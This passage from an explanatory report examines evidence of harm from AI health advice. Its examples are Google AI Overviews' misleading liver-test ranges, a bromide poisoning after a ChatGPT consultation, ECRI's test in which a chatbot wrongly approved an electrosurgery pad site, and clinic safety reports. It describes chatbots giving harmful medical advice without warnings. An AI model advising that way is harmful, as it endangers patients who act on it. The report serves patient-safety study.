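Android Authority reported that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still brought up summaries at first. Storyboard18 reported that these no longer appeared a few hours later, though Google still offered to answer in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Edwards reported that summaries the Guardian had criticized on other topics stayed online. At the end of January, the British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded search could still produce a misleading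 answer. Blocking a search does not correct whatever caused the model's error.

Leaving out context can also cause needless alarm. In a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog post, a doctor training in internal medicine describes a patient whose chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation because of a mildly abnormal number. The patient brought the advice to the doctor, who could put the result in context. Someone with falsely normal results has less reason to see a doctor.

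### Case reports and patient-safety bodies

The best-known case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the reference range (7.3 mg/L).

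The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. The man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Models in the pediatric insulin study often had the same fault.

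Newer chatbots may no longer make this particular error. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question to four of them in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth was more concerned about what they left out of their answers to common health questions.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical devices and patient safety, named the misuse of chatbots its top health technology hazard for 2026. Its clearest example involves electrosurgery, in which an electric current cuts tissue or seals blood vessels and leaves the body through a pad stuck to the skin. ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly said it could. The pad needs even contact with skin over muscle, because over bone the current can concentrate in a small area and burn the patient.

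ECRI ran this test itself, and no patient was involved. It tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, not products designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (Blum, 2026) explains that the hazard list draws on surveys of members, published research, laboratory tests and incident investigations. The chatbots' first place on the list therefore reflects ECRI's judgment about priorities and doesn't measure how often chatbots hurt people.

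Penda's staff, who can report any safety concern, filed 12 reports during Korom and colleagues' study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. In three of the seven, the tool had raised an alert that the officer did not see or did not follow. One of these patients was an infant with low oxygen levels, who died. In three others, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of these reports involved a woman in her first trimester who received a contraindicated medicine. Reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

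None of these reports describes a patient harmed by a wrong monitoring interval. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a late test causes no sudden event, and few people would think to check who or what chose the test date once the disease has progressed.

### Why incident counts give no error rate

The number of incident reports depends on much more than how often a model is wrong:

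reports = people advised × share harmed by an error × share of those harms that someone notices, traces to the model and reports

*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If its advice harmed one in a million of them each week, it would harm about 12,000 people a year. If one in 1,000 of those harms led to a published report, there would be 12 reports. There would also be 12 if the rate of harm were ten times as high and the rate of reporting a tenth as high.

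Even a clinic network with a reporting system records only a small fraction of errors. The physicians' ratings imply that roughly 20,000 of the visits in Korom and colleagues' study contained a treatment error, but the 12 safety reports were the only ones filed. Most of those errors were presumably minor, but nobody could have estimated how many there were from the reports.

Outside a clinic, there is usually no system for tracking these errors. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chatbot's guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The bromide case is an example, because the doctors had to reconstruct the advice from the patient's memory and their own test.

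Published cases also favor unusual events. A bromide level 230 times the normal limit makes doctors ask what the patient has been doing. A stroke in a patient with a mechanical valve and an INR of 2.2 looks like a known complication, and perhaps nobody will ask whether a chatbot suggested the INR target.

Incident databases also make errors hard to count, because one entry can cover several errors and any number of people. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) is a single entry based on a news article, regardless of how many people saw the liver ranges, and it combines the liver summaries with errors about cancer.

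Calculating an error rate requires a defined sample of answers, including the harmless ones. Agweyu and colleagues could calculate that 7.8% of the first version's responses were harmful because they drew records at random from the clinics' database and had physicians review them. The companies that run public chatbots and search summaries hold the equivalent records. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined other charities in asking the British government for safety standards and for proper monitoring of how AI-generated health information affects patients.
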